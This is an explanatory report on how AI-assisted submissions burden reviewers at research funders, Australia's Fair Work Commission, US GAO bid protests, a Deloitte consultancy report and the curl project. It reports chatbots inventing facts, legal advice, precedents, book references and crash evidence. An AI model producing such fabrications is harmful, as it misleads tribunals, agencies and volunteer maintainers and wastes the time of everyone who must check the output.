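Panels were never very good at separating strong proposals from adequate ones. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, examined 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The average correlation was 0.24 between two reviewers' scores and 0.38 between two panel members' scores, where 1 means they ranked the proposals in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. AI may have weakened a process that already involved a good deal of luck.

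### The NSF and NIH proposals

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in August, allows a partial test of these arguments. The study uses confidential proposals from two large US research universities, about 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to NIH. They include failed proposals, which researchers can rarely study. It also uses the public summaries of 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards. All the proposals and awards had start dates from 2021 to 2025.

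They estimated the share of sentences that AI had modified by comparing the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from 2021 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of the same abstracts. To measure distinctiveness, they used software that gives each abstract a set of coordinates, with similar research close together. They calculated an abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked it against others from that year. Like the editors of *Organization Science*, they compared each researcher's proposals and awards only with others from the same researcher.

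AI use rose sharply from 2023. The table compares abstracts a quarter of the way up the range of AI use with those three-quarters of the way up.

| Outcome with higher AI use | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness rank of awards | About 5 points lower | About 4 points lower |
| Chance of funding | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from funded projects | No clear difference | About 5% more |

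The extra NIH papers were not among the most highly cited. Among the confidential proposals, those with higher AI use also tended to be less distinctive. The team analysed funded, unfunded and pending applications together.

Qian and colleagues found a correlation between AI use and less distinctive proposals, not the causal effect implied by the Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Researchers may use AI more when they propose safe projects. When the team had AI rewrite the 2021 abstracts, the abstracts remained about as distinctive, so the difference lies in what people propose and not just in how they word it.

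The NIH result does not fit a simple version of the quality-compression argument. If AI had made writing useless as a signal, using more AI should not have improved an applicant's chances. But better prose may not explain the advantage, since abstracts with more AI use were harder to read. NIH reviewers may instead have preferred projects that resembled recent awards. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may reward incremental, achievable work more than NSF does, though they did not test this.

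The NSF result could mean that polished writing no longer helps applicants there, or that it never did. The study covered only 1,600 proposals, so it could also have missed a small effect. Neither result shows whether panels have become worse at picking good research. Testing that would require following the unfunded projects too.

### Caps and resubmission limits

NIH now accepts no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. The agency says it set the cap because large numbers of rapid applications from one person "may unfairly strain" its review process. The cap stops anyone from submitting 40 at once but will do little to reduce the total number of applications. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six. If those people averaged ten applications each and everyone else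 averaged 1.5, a cap of six would reduce the total by about 3%.

Limits on the number of applications directly affect a few prolific scientists, but they could also hurt junior researchers. An application with several principal investigators counts towards each one's limit, so a senior scientist with one application left may be less willing to share it with a junior researcher.

NIH also refuses to consider applications "substantially developed by AI". Rees calls such bans unenforceable because detection produces many false positives. The rule also creates work for universities. At the University of California, San Francisco, *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their application.

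On 16 April 2026, Leptin announced that the ERC would try to limit resubmissions by making each ban on reapplying after a poor score a year longer. The ERC had already added panel members and asked people not to apply too early, and she wrote that reducing applications was the only remaining way to relieve reviewers. Researchers protested in an open letter, and Times Higher Education's *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry* (2026) reports fears that the plan would "discourage bold ideas". Applicants who expect a long ban if they fail have good reason to propose something safe.

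Thirteen days later the ERC dropped the change for four of its five main schemes, in the same year that it opened Starting Grants to many more people. Under the rules it kept for 2027, applicants who received a C, the lowest score, in the first stage of either of the previous two calls cannot apply, nor can those who received a B in the last one (ERC, 2026). The ERC widened only the limits on Synergy Grants, so a poor score in an individual scheme now also bars a researcher from joining a Synergy application.

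Resubmission bans harm early-career researchers most, because their eligibility runs out. A two-year ban takes up a fifth of the Starting Grant window, whereas an established scientist can wait out the ban and still apply for an Advanced Grant.

### Moving the work elsewhere

UKRI adopted eight measures in October 2026, aiming to halve application processing times by 2031. One is to limit applications more often when it expects a surge. *Demand management for funding applications* allows UKRI to cap the number from each organisation, and university research offices keep track. If 30 people at a university want to apply but it may submit only three applications, someone there has to read all 30 proposals or choose without reading them.

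Salmon cites an earlier review for UKRI that found universities may reduce the total work by using a shorter selection process, but may have less experience of choosing well. A newcomer whom nobody on the internal committee knows could be rejected before any outside expert reads the application.

UKRI is also expanding distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. A pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. Each applicant is also a reviewer, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. Rivals reading each other's work might catch false claims that a panel would miss, but they have just as much reason to mark down a strong competitor. Every applicant also has to spend time reviewing, including the great majority who will not get a grant.

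Other measures require more work from funders. UKRI plans to interview applicants for higher-risk awards, which can test whether they understand their own proposals. It also plans a trial in which its staff reject weak applications before review. It is more cautious about using AI to assess applications and will begin by comparing AI judgments of past applications with the decisions people made.

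CRANE, a UKRI-supported network that funds cybersecurity research, had already gone much further. It used AI to reject half the proposals in a call before anyone read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that September. After academics objected, CRANE agreed to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026), so it will now have to read the proposals that AI had rejected.

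The best of the six small AI models Yusuf tested had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores. If scores follow a bell curve, using that model to reject the lower-ranked half of applications would eliminate nearly a third of the proposals that reviewers placed in their top tenth. CRANE's tool may have been more accurate. A single human reviewer would do only slightly better than Yusuf's best model, but funders do not normally let one reviewer reject half the applications.

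NIH bans its reviewers from using AI to write critiques. This protects applicants from careless AI reviews, but it leaves reviewers assessing AI-assisted applications no faster than before. The ban may also be hard to enforce, judging by the ICML reviewers who admitted breaking a similar one.

### Lotteries and track records

Research POP describes a plan, proposed by some researchers, in which reviewers would identify a group of leading proposals without ranking them, and the funder would draw lots among them. If ERC panels picked the best 1,000 Starting Grant proposals, each would have a 37% chance of winning one of the 373 grants. The panels would still have to read all 7,710 proposals, but they would not have to argue over whether one ranks 370th or 380th.

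A lottery would disadvantage applicants whom a panel would have ranked at the very top, since they could lose the draw. Panel members agree so weakly, though, that some of these applicants would have owed their rank partly to luck. Early-career applicants who reach the draw would have the same chance as famous ones. A lottery rewards people for entering several proposals, so it also needs a cap. The ERC's original plan for 2027 allowed one proposal per applicant, according to UKRO's *ERC announces changes in its 2027 Work Programme*.

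Rees and Wilsdon would rather judge applicants less on what they write and more on what they have done. They suggest using AI to build a profile of each applicant's research and check whether it matches the claims in the proposal. Panels now mostly lack this kind of fact-checking. The approach would also favour people who have already had grants, and RoRI acknowledges the risk to early-career researchers and less prestigious institutions. Rees says funders should adjust their expectations to suit the applicant's career stage.

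Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* favours a retrospective system that gives more money to researchers who finish and publish what they promised. It accepts that this works poorly for beginners and for risky research, but argues that every funding system lacks information about both.

A track record is also only as reliable as the papers in it. A funder that relied on publication lists would spend less time reading proposals, but it would depend more on checks by editors and reviewers, who are also short of time.

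## Government agencies: employment claims, bid protests and a consultant's report

A public tribunal has to deal with every claim the law allows, while a research funder can limit how many proposals it accepts. At Australia's employment tribunal, AI has mainly added to the number of claims. In US disputes over government contracts, companies have cited precedents that do not exist. Errors can also appear in documents that agencies buy. In 2025, an academic found false references in a report that the consultancy Deloitte had sold to the Australian government.

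### Employment claims in Australia

The Fair Work Commission handles unfair dismissal claims and many other workplace disputes. Its president, Adam Hatcher, gave most of the totals below in a May 2026 talk to lawyers, which QLS Proctor reported in *Fair Work Commission President reveals 'perfect storm' as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026).

| Year to June | Applications | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30,000–31,000 | |
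| 2024 | 40,190 | about +32% |
| 2025 | 44,075 | +10% |
| 2026 (expected) | 53,000–54,000 | about +21% |

The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) gives the exact 2025 total and reports 44,039 applications in the first ten months of the following year, close to the pace Hatcher expected. Meanwhile, the government cut the Commission's funding by about A$2 million from roughly A$111 million. Funding per application therefore fell by about a fifth in a year, although the budget also pays for other work, such as setting minimum employment conditions.

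Branden Deysel might never have brought his claim against Electra Lift without a chatbot. He resigned in October 2022 and had 21 days to claim that the company had forced him to resign. He applied in 2025, after a delay of 919 days, and included an extract of ChatGPT's advice that Electra had broken various employment laws. The deputy president who heard the case could "see no basis for this advice", according to the Fair Work Commission's *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025). ChatGPT had also told Deysel to consult a lawyer or a union, but he did not.

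The deputy president suspected AI because the application did not address what the law required, and Deysel confirmed this at a video conference. The claim was so late that the deputy president could reject it at the end of the conference without hearing from Electra, but Electra had already prepared its objections and sent someone to attend. The deputy president called the claim "hopeless" and wrote that it had wasted the resources of the Commission and the employer.

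In a February speech covered in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, Hatcher said that tools such as ChatGPT had made it harder to identify and dispose of claims with no reasonable prospects. When he posed as a dismissed worker and asked ChatGPT for help, it produced an application and a witness statement in less than ten minutes. It invented parts of the story and suggested how much compensation to expect. The Commission was also starting to miss its target of issuing decisions within 12 weeks.

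Employers have to answer these claims too. In research for the Commission, summarised in Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026), one employer reported a nearly tenfold increase in contested dismissals since early 2024. That figure can't be generalised to the whole country. The research also describes companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars defending speculative claims.

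### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Hatcher first suspected that the rise in claims was an after-effect of the pandemic on the labour market, but it went on for too long. *President's statement* (2026) argues that dismissal claims used to follow the labour market and stopped doing so around when chatbots became popular. The Commission also found AI-generated language in many applications. Hatcher concludes that AI is the main cause of the rise, which he called "the only reasonable inference" in his February speech.

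The survey evidence suggests that AI could explain most of the growth in applications, but does not prove it. About 40% of applicants surveyed admitted to using AI. If that share applied to all of the roughly 53,500 applications expected in 2026, about 21,400 would involve AI, slightly fewer than the 23,000 added since 2023. For AI to explain most of the growth, more than half of those 21,400 applications would have to be ones that would not have been made without it. Commission members thought AI played a part in 50–75% of recent cases. At 75%, the share would have to be only three in ten. Both calculations are rough because the survey covered only dismissal-related claims, not everything the Commission receives.

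The timing also makes it harder to attribute the increase to AI. The largest jump came in the year to June 2024, when AI drafting still seems to have been uncommon, at least in Shah and Levy's sample of US federal complaints. Australians may have taken up chatbots faster, or asked them for advice and then written the application themselves, which an AI-text detector would miss. If neither happened, something else must have caused much of that first jump, and AI better explains the later growth.

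The types of claim that grew fastest fit Hatcher's argument. An unfair dismissal claim requires a minimum period of employment, but a "general protections" claim, which alleges that an employer acted for a prohibited reason, does not. According to the Commission's research, chatbots direct people who are ineligible to claim unfair dismissal to general protections claims instead. Hatcher reported that unfair dismissal claims had risen by 41%, general protections claims involving a dismissal by 62%, and those not involving a dismissal by 135%. This redirection cannot explain the 135% rise, however, because those applicants were not complaining about a dismissal.

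### Disclosure and earlier screening

Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose how they used it and confirm that they checked the result. The Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026) adds that witness statements must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words. According to Hall & Wilcox, an Australian law firm, a person has to do the checking, so running a document through another AI tool does not count. If an applicant breaks the rules, the Commission can give the document less weight, dismiss the case or order the applicant to pay costs.

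Lawyers and paid agents must also add a link to every case they cite, so that the employer or the Commission can open it without searching. The submitter has to find the case to link to it, though the case may still not support the argument. The Commission considered extending this rule to everyone, but worried that people without a representative would struggle to add links.

These requirements apply only after someone has decided to make a claim. The Commission's research found that AI influenced people most before that point, by encouraging them to apply and inflating their hopes. Even if Deysel had truthfully ticked a box saying he used ChatGPT, and had checked his dates and names, he could still have filed his claim 919 days late. Hatcher has also made the application form more demanding, but he acknowledged that a cynic would expect AI to complete the new form too.

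A pilot scheme may do more to reduce employers' costs. Commission staff contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, and try to settle the dispute informally. The Commission says this has resolved many cases quickly. It has not published figures showing how many of those cases had any merit, or whether applicants gave up good claims. Hatcher also wants Parliament to give the Commission more power to dismiss cases with no reasonable prospect of success.

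Ashurst, another law firm, advises employers to seek costs orders against people who use AI to pursue claims they cannot win. Such orders could reimburse employers, but someone who has just lost a job may have little money, and the threat of an order could deter people with good claims. AI helps some of these people, and *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) mentions a self-represented litigant who used it to build a successful case at the Commission.

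### False precedents in US bid protests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, also hears bid protests, in which a company objects to how a federal agency awarded a contract or to the terms on which it invited offers. The agency defends its decision, so either the agency's lawyers or GAO's can catch a false citation.

GAO issued its first published warning about AI-invented precedents on 7 May 2025, in a protest by Raven Investigations & Security Consulting. Raven had cited decisions that do not exist and misdescribed real ones. GAO dismissed the protest because the agency had ended the order in dispute, but it warned that using AI without checking its output "wastes the time of all parties and GAO". Owen (2025), a former GAO hearing officer, does not say in *May 2025 Bid Protest Sustain of the Month* whether GAO or the agency noticed the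 citations first. Owen adds that GAO dismissed 67 protests that month and published only three of the decisions, so similar cases may well have gone unreported.

Two days after the Raven decision, a small Las Vegas company called Oready protested the Bureau of Indian Education's terms for hiring a counsellor at a South Dakota school. The bureau's lawyer found that three of Oready's citations were fictitious or inaccurate. GAO dismissed the protest on 5 June because the bureau had agreed to reconsider the terms, and warned Oready that it could face sanctions if it submitted such citations again.

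Oready protested the revised terms three weeks later, with more false citations. GAO asked for an explanation and copies of five of the cited decisions. Oready replied that a team without lawyers had done the research by hand and made "manual mismatches", according to GAO's decision of 13 August (*Oready, LLC*, 2025). GAO thought the errors looked like unchecked AI output. It gave Oready another warning and dismissed this protest too, because the bureau had again agreed to make changes.

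Oready had also filed three protests in June over contracts for a speech therapist, an occupational therapist and a school psychologist at schools in Wyoming and Arizona. This time GAO found the false citations itself, after it had told the bureau to prepare a full report on each protest. The examples below come from GAO's second *Oready, LLC* decision (2025), dated 25 September.

| What Oready cited | What GAO found |
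|---|---|
| *Trailboss Enterprises*, B-417212.2 | GAO never issued this file number |
| *JRS Staffing Services*, B-409407 | A real company's name with the number of an unrelated decision, *JCMS* |
| *Kathpal Technologies*, B-291637.2, on letters of intent | A real decision about past performance that never mentions letters of intent |

GAO was unusually well placed to check these citations because the precedents were its own and it knows which file numbers it has used. It still had to read *Kathpal* to establish that Oready had misrepresented the decision.

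GAO asked Oready to explain 15 citations and send copies of the decisions. This moves some of the work back to the submitter, who cannot produce a copy of an invented decision. Oready called individual errors a "typo" or "erroneous", and denied using AI. GAO dismissed all three protests as an abuse of its process, writing that the problem was Oready's repeated failure to verify its citations, whatever method it had used to find them. GAO did not decide whether Oready had used AI, so it did not need an AI-text detector.

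Oready's complaints may have had some merit despite the citations. The bureau had twice agreed to revise the terms for the school counsellor, although the first time it had also received no viable offers. GAO saved itself further work by dismissing the later protests without ruling on them, but it never decided whether the terms for the three other jobs were fair.

### When GAO treats a protest as abuse

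GAO claims an inherent right to dismiss protests that undermine its process. It considers all the circumstances and has no fixed number of false citations that leads to dismissal. In Oready's case, the most important factor was that the company kept submitting false citations after a warning.

GAO's *The JAAW Group, LLC* (2026) concerns a company with no such history. The Army reported that some of JAAW's citations were missing or irrelevant, and GAO asked for copies of all five cases JAAW had cited. JAAW withdrew one that did not exist and one on a different subject. GAO dismissed the protest because its factual claims were wrong, and it only warned JAAW about the citations.

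A company can also lose a protest this way on its first offence if it lies about the facts. In GAO's *Aim for AdVantage, LLC* (2026), a company claimed that it had spent the two hours before a noon deadline trying to upload its proposal. The Army's computer specialists found from the system's logs that nobody had tried to open the company's account until 12:58. GAO dismissed the protest because the company had misrepresented events that it knew about and could have checked. The decision does not mention AI, but it shows that a false statement can take much more work to check than a false citation, since GAO could look up a precedent in its own files but only the Army had the logs.

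Dismissal does not compensate the agency for its lawyers' time. It also seems to have done little to deter Oready, which continued to file protests after the September decision. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* counts 15 protests by the company in eight months. A company that drafts protests with a chatbot and represents itself loses very little when GAO dismisses one. GAO can impose a stronger penalty, and in 2016 it suspended Latvian Connection for a year over repeated baseless protests.

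Burr & Forman, a US law firm, found 23 protests at GAO in 2025 with signs of AI misuse, out of about 1,800 protests a year. GAO issued ten warnings and one sanction. The true number is probably higher, because most protests end without a published decision. Timm's *GAO Warns Protesters of AI Sanctions* mentions at least one protest in which the agency complained about citations to non-existent precedents but GAO published nothing.

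An opponent may not catch every error. In a separate dispute at the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears military contractors' claims, government lawyers spent considerable time listing the false citations in a law firm's brief. The board then did its own check and found others they had missed. More than 70% of the citations were inaccurate, and the board struck the brief from the case.

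### The Deloitte report

Australia's employment department hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended, and Deloitte was to examine both its code and the rules it applied.

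Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. After publication, Christopher Rudge, who studies welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited his colleagues with work they had not written. Accounting Times reports that he found over a dozen such fabrications. DigiconAsia puts the number of fictitious references at up to 20, including an invented book attributed to a real law professor. The report also misquoted a Federal Court judgment, according to SightsIn Plus' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI errors*. The *Australian Financial Review* published Rudge's findings in August, and Deloitte later admitted using AI.

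The department had to deal with the errors after it accepted the report. It raised them with Deloitte for several weeks and held a meeting on 5 September. In a letter published as DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it complained that the false citations "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the work. It released a corrected version on 3 October, with a note describing "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", which sounds much less serious. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department's web page for the report, shows that it replaced the text again in February 2026, so at least some errors had survived the first correction.

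Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the price, according to a Senate hearing described in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. The Greens had called for tougher treatment of consultants and considered the refund far too small. The refund at least compensates the buyer, unlike the fines lawyers pay to courts, but nobody has published a figure for the staff time spent on the corrections. Rudge, who did the checking that the department and Deloitte had not done, was not a party to the contract.

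### Why the buyer did not check

Checking the references would have cost the department little. If the report had 150 references and a staff member paid A$100 an hour spent three minutes on each, the check would have cost A$750, less than 0.2% of what the department paid Deloitte. If a flawed report would cost the department A$100,000 in extra work and embarrassment, the check would be worthwhile as long as the chance of serious errors was above 0.75%.

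A buyer may put the chance lower than that because of what it has paid. The department wrote to Deloitte that it had "expected the highest level of quality assurance", so it presumably believed that the price already included such a check. Checking again would have meant paying for the same work twice. Skipping the check seems more sensible when a firm charges more and has a better reputation, but neither its price nor its reputation is evidence that anyone opened the sources.

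Agencies also hire consultants when they lack the knowledge or staff to do the work themselves, which makes the result hard for them to judge. Any official could have looked up the titles in a library catalogue, but Rudge knew the professor and the subject well enough to tell that the book was wrong without looking for it. An official who did not know the field would have seen a plausible title by a real expert.

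The review was also supposed to be independent, and a department that questions a consultant's evidence too closely can look as if it wants a more favourable conclusion. Checking whether a cited book exists does not create that problem, so a buyer could write this check into the contract. The buyer could require a link or a copy for every source, as the Fair Work Commission does for lawyers' citations and GAO does when it has doubts, and withhold the last payment until someone has opened a sample of the sources.

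Unlike a court brief, the report had no opposing party to check it. The consultant wanted to be paid and the department wanted a finished review. Welfare recipients had the most to lose from a bad review but had no part in commissioning it. Even the Department of Finance, which oversees the government's consulting contracts, learned of the errors from the media.

### Regulators with no opposing party

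The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* reports growth similar to the Fair Work Commission's at Australia's financial complaints authority and New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal. The complaints authority settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, so it is closer to a tribunal than to a regulator that licenses products. As at the Commission, the company facing a claim has a reason to point out errors in it.

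A medicines regulator usually assesses an application without an opposing party to challenge it. As with grant proposals, rivals rarely see the full file because much of it is confidential. Staff who find a false reference can ask the company to correct it without telling the public, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that errors are rare.

Patent applications are easier for outsiders to check because most become public, usually 18 months after filing. A competitor could check whether the earlier inventions and scientific papers an application cites are real, but it has little reason to spend money on this until a patent threatens its own products. For most applications, the patent examiner may be the only person outside the applicant's team who ever looks at the sources.

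## Vulnerability reports to the curl software project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and other software can build it in as a library. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates that there are about thirty billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A security flaw in curl could therefore affect almost anyone, so the maintainers ask people to report any they find. In 2025 many of these reports were worthless, and in 2026 most of them described a real problem. This makes curl the clearest available test of whether better AI relieves the people who do the checking.

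### Why an expert has to read each report

From April 2019 to January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, offering to pay for reports of security flaws submitted through HackerOne, a website that manages such programmes. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg.

One of the seven maintainers on curl's security team usually replies to a report within an hour, and several then spend hours to days working out whether the claim is true (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

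Curl's maintainers also have to decide whether a real bug is a vulnerability, meaning an attacker could use it to do harm. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes a 2022 report that a malicious server could make curl loop endlessly. He classed this as an ordinary bug because a server can always stall a transfer anyway, but the person who reported it disagreed. That judgment requires knowing both the code and how people use it.

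### One bogus report

On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to an area of memory than that area can hold, which may let an attacker run their own code. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix, and the user had a decent reputation on the site.

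Nineteen minutes later, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow, so he asked where it was. The replies contained more invented details, and after several rounds of questions he closed the report that afternoon. He saw signs that a chatbot had written the replies but could not be sure. The bounty did not cover this code, which was still experimental.

Later reports came with invented evidence. In May 2025, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) described a crash in curl and included the contents of the computer's memory registers and a program to reproduce the crash. The function that supposedly crashed does not exist in curl, and the debugging session was made up. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

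Stenberg wrote in his blog post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report generally occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight such reports had arrived in the previous week. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, so one bad report can use up all their curl time for the week.

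### The bounty's record

Secondary sources give different figures for how much the bounty paid and for how many flaws, mostly because the totals kept growing. The May 2025 figures come from Open Source Security's *curl vs ai with daniel stenberg* (2025), and the others from Stenberg's posts.

| Date | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 64 | Over $70,000 |
| May 2025 | 78 | $86,000 |
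| July 2025 | 81 | Over $90,000 |
| January 2026 | 87 | Over $100,000 |

By January 2024 the curl project had received 415 reports. About 15% were vulnerabilities, 19% were ordinary bugs, and the other 66% were neither. In 2025 the share of vulnerabilities fell below 5%. This raised the number of other reports the team read for each confirmed vulnerability from between five and six to at least 19.

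Only about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025 were obvious AI slop, Stenberg's term for AI-generated reports that nobody has checked. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of it better. He also suggested that researchers might have already found the easy flaws. The many vulnerabilities people found in 2026 show that plenty remained, although they may have been hard to find without AI.

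### Disclosure, bans and shaming

In May 2025 Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood their own report, according to an announcement quoted by the blogger Willison. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI.

He also began banning anyone who submitted slop, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. arXiv's one-year ban is harder to evade because most researchers want credit under their own names. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation after a bad report, but that matters only to people who plan to keep using the platform. Public ridicule worked a little better but did not stop the reports. Many reporters sincerely believed they had found a flaw, so they had no reason to expect a penalty.

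By December the team was receiving up to twelve reports a week through HackerOne. None of the twelve was a vulnerability. In his *Daniel's week* email of 20 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that he felt he had done nothing but handle security reports that week. In January seven more reports arrived within 16 hours, none of them valid (Peters, 2026). The bounty ended on 31 January.

### From false reports to real ones

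It was not clear at first how much this had helped, because the project had also moved its reporting to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Reports became less frequent, but Stenberg wrote in an email on 12 February 2026 that slop had already turned up there too. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so on 1 March the project returned to HackerOne without the rewards.

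That month the reports improved. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another post on Stenberg's blog, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate by April, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the slop. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. On 14 May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, which Stenberg compared to two months' worth in 2024 in an email of 18 May. About ten a day arrived for several days in October.

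When someone asked on social media what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The project had in fact stopped paying for reports a few weeks earlier, which may have driven away some careless reporters but would not explain the increase in good reports. AI tools had also been finding real flaws before the bounty closed. In an email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg credited them with all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

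Slop has been practically gone since the spring, according to Stenberg (2026) in *ignore the slop*, although in August 2026 the team banned a researcher whose AI had badly misled him. Stenberg considers the new problem, a high volume of good reports, much harder.

### Rewards and other projects

Stenberg acknowledged in 2025 that ending curl's bounty might lead skilled researchers to stop looking for flaws, but he thought the project might have to accept that risk. When he closed the programme, he predicted that the best reporters would still come forward. By mid-November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the 87 confirmed through the bounty in almost seven years.

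This supports Stenberg's prediction, but it doesn't show that rewards are useless. Some of the 81 may have come from the project's own scans. A reward used to pay for days of human effort, and AI now does much of that work cheaply. These numbers can't show whether a well-paid expert would have found a more serious vulnerability.

A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested keeping a small bounty and charging $10 per report, with $20 back for a valid one. At the 2025 rate of one valid report in 20, curl would have kept $180 from every 20 reports. If each of the 19 false reports took the team four hours, that would be about $2.40 per hour of work. The fee would be more useful as a deterrent. A report with a 1% chance of winning $500 is worth $5 to the sender, so with a $10 fee the sender would lose money on average. Stenberg prefers not to charge because international payments and refunds would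 create more work, and a fee would also deter some people who had found real flaws.

Comparisons with other projects cast doubt on how much bounties contributed to the problem. HackerOne's data for the year before the closure show that reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. A member of Stenberg's audience described a 600% increase in reports at a project that had never offered a bounty. Stenberg still suspects that money was a big part of curl's problem, but he cannot explain why curl fared worse than the others.

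The surge of good reports in 2026 was more widespread. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby, said they were seeing the same trend. He calls the poll unscientific, and projects without a surge had less reason to answer. But Ruby had not seen the rise in reports that curl saw in 2025, so curl's fame and its decision to stop paying do not fully explain the 2026 surge.

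### Where the time goes

The table roughly estimates the time lost to false reports and the time spent on real ones. Stenberg's posts imply about one report a day in 2026 and half that in 2025. For 2026, the table counts 15% of reports as vulnerabilities, the share in April, and 43% as ordinary bugs, the share he gives for most of the year. He gives no bug share for 2025, so the table assumes a fifth, about the same as before 2024. The hours per report are also assumptions.

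| Outcome | Reports in 100 days, 2025 | Reports in 100 days, 2026 | Hours per report | Total hours, 2025 | Total hours, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38 | 42 | 4 | 152 | 168 |
| Ordinary bug | 10 | 43 | 6 | 60 | 258 |
| Vulnerability | 2 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 300 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | | 252 | 726 |

On these figures, the team's work nearly triples, and almost all of the increase comes from real problems. False reports fall from 76% to 42% of the total, but their number hardly changes because the total doubles. Few of the newer false reports are pure invention, and more of them than before describe behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about or duplicate someone else's report. The 81 confirmed vulnerabilities suggest that the share of valid reports rose above 15% later in the year. If so, the team spent less time on false reports than the table shows and more on real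 ones.

A real vulnerability takes longer because, after confirming it, the maintainers have to agree on its severity, write a patch, work out which versions contain the flaw and publish a detailed warning. AI has made one step easier, since reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. But Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick anyway, and that better reports take more time to assess. They are also very long, and one in December 2025 ran to 736 lines.

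Unlike time spent on slop, this work makes curl safer, at least when the flaw could hurt someone. Many of the new reports concern combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The team can't just dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because a reporter can appeal if it refuses to assign a CVE, which is an entry in the main public catalogue of security flaws. In one such case, curl fixed the bug in December 2025, and the organisation that hears appeals asked for the project's reasons three times between February and June 2026 before agreeing that the bug did not deserve an entry.

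Ignoring AI-assisted reports would be dangerous too. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanning tool to find curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team confirmed the vulnerability within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

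By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had become worried about his hours. He wrote in an email on 5 June that he had apologised to other contributors because the reports had kept him from reviewing their changes.

### Reducing the load

In July 2026 the project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and no emergency came up. The pause was still risky, because if someone had found September's serious flaw at the start of July, the team would not have read the report until August.

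Reports stayed infrequent for a while after the break, but the October surge led the project to make a more lasting change. Since 26 October, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of submissions fall below high severity. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this spreads the work on each report among more people but does not reduce it. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users can install the fix.

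The team has become stricter about what counts as even a minor vulnerability. AI-assisted code contributions have also risen, so the team now allows each person only two open proposals at a time, much as NIH caps grant applications. Code is easier to screen than a security claim because about 200 automated checks run on each proposal before a maintainer has to look at it.

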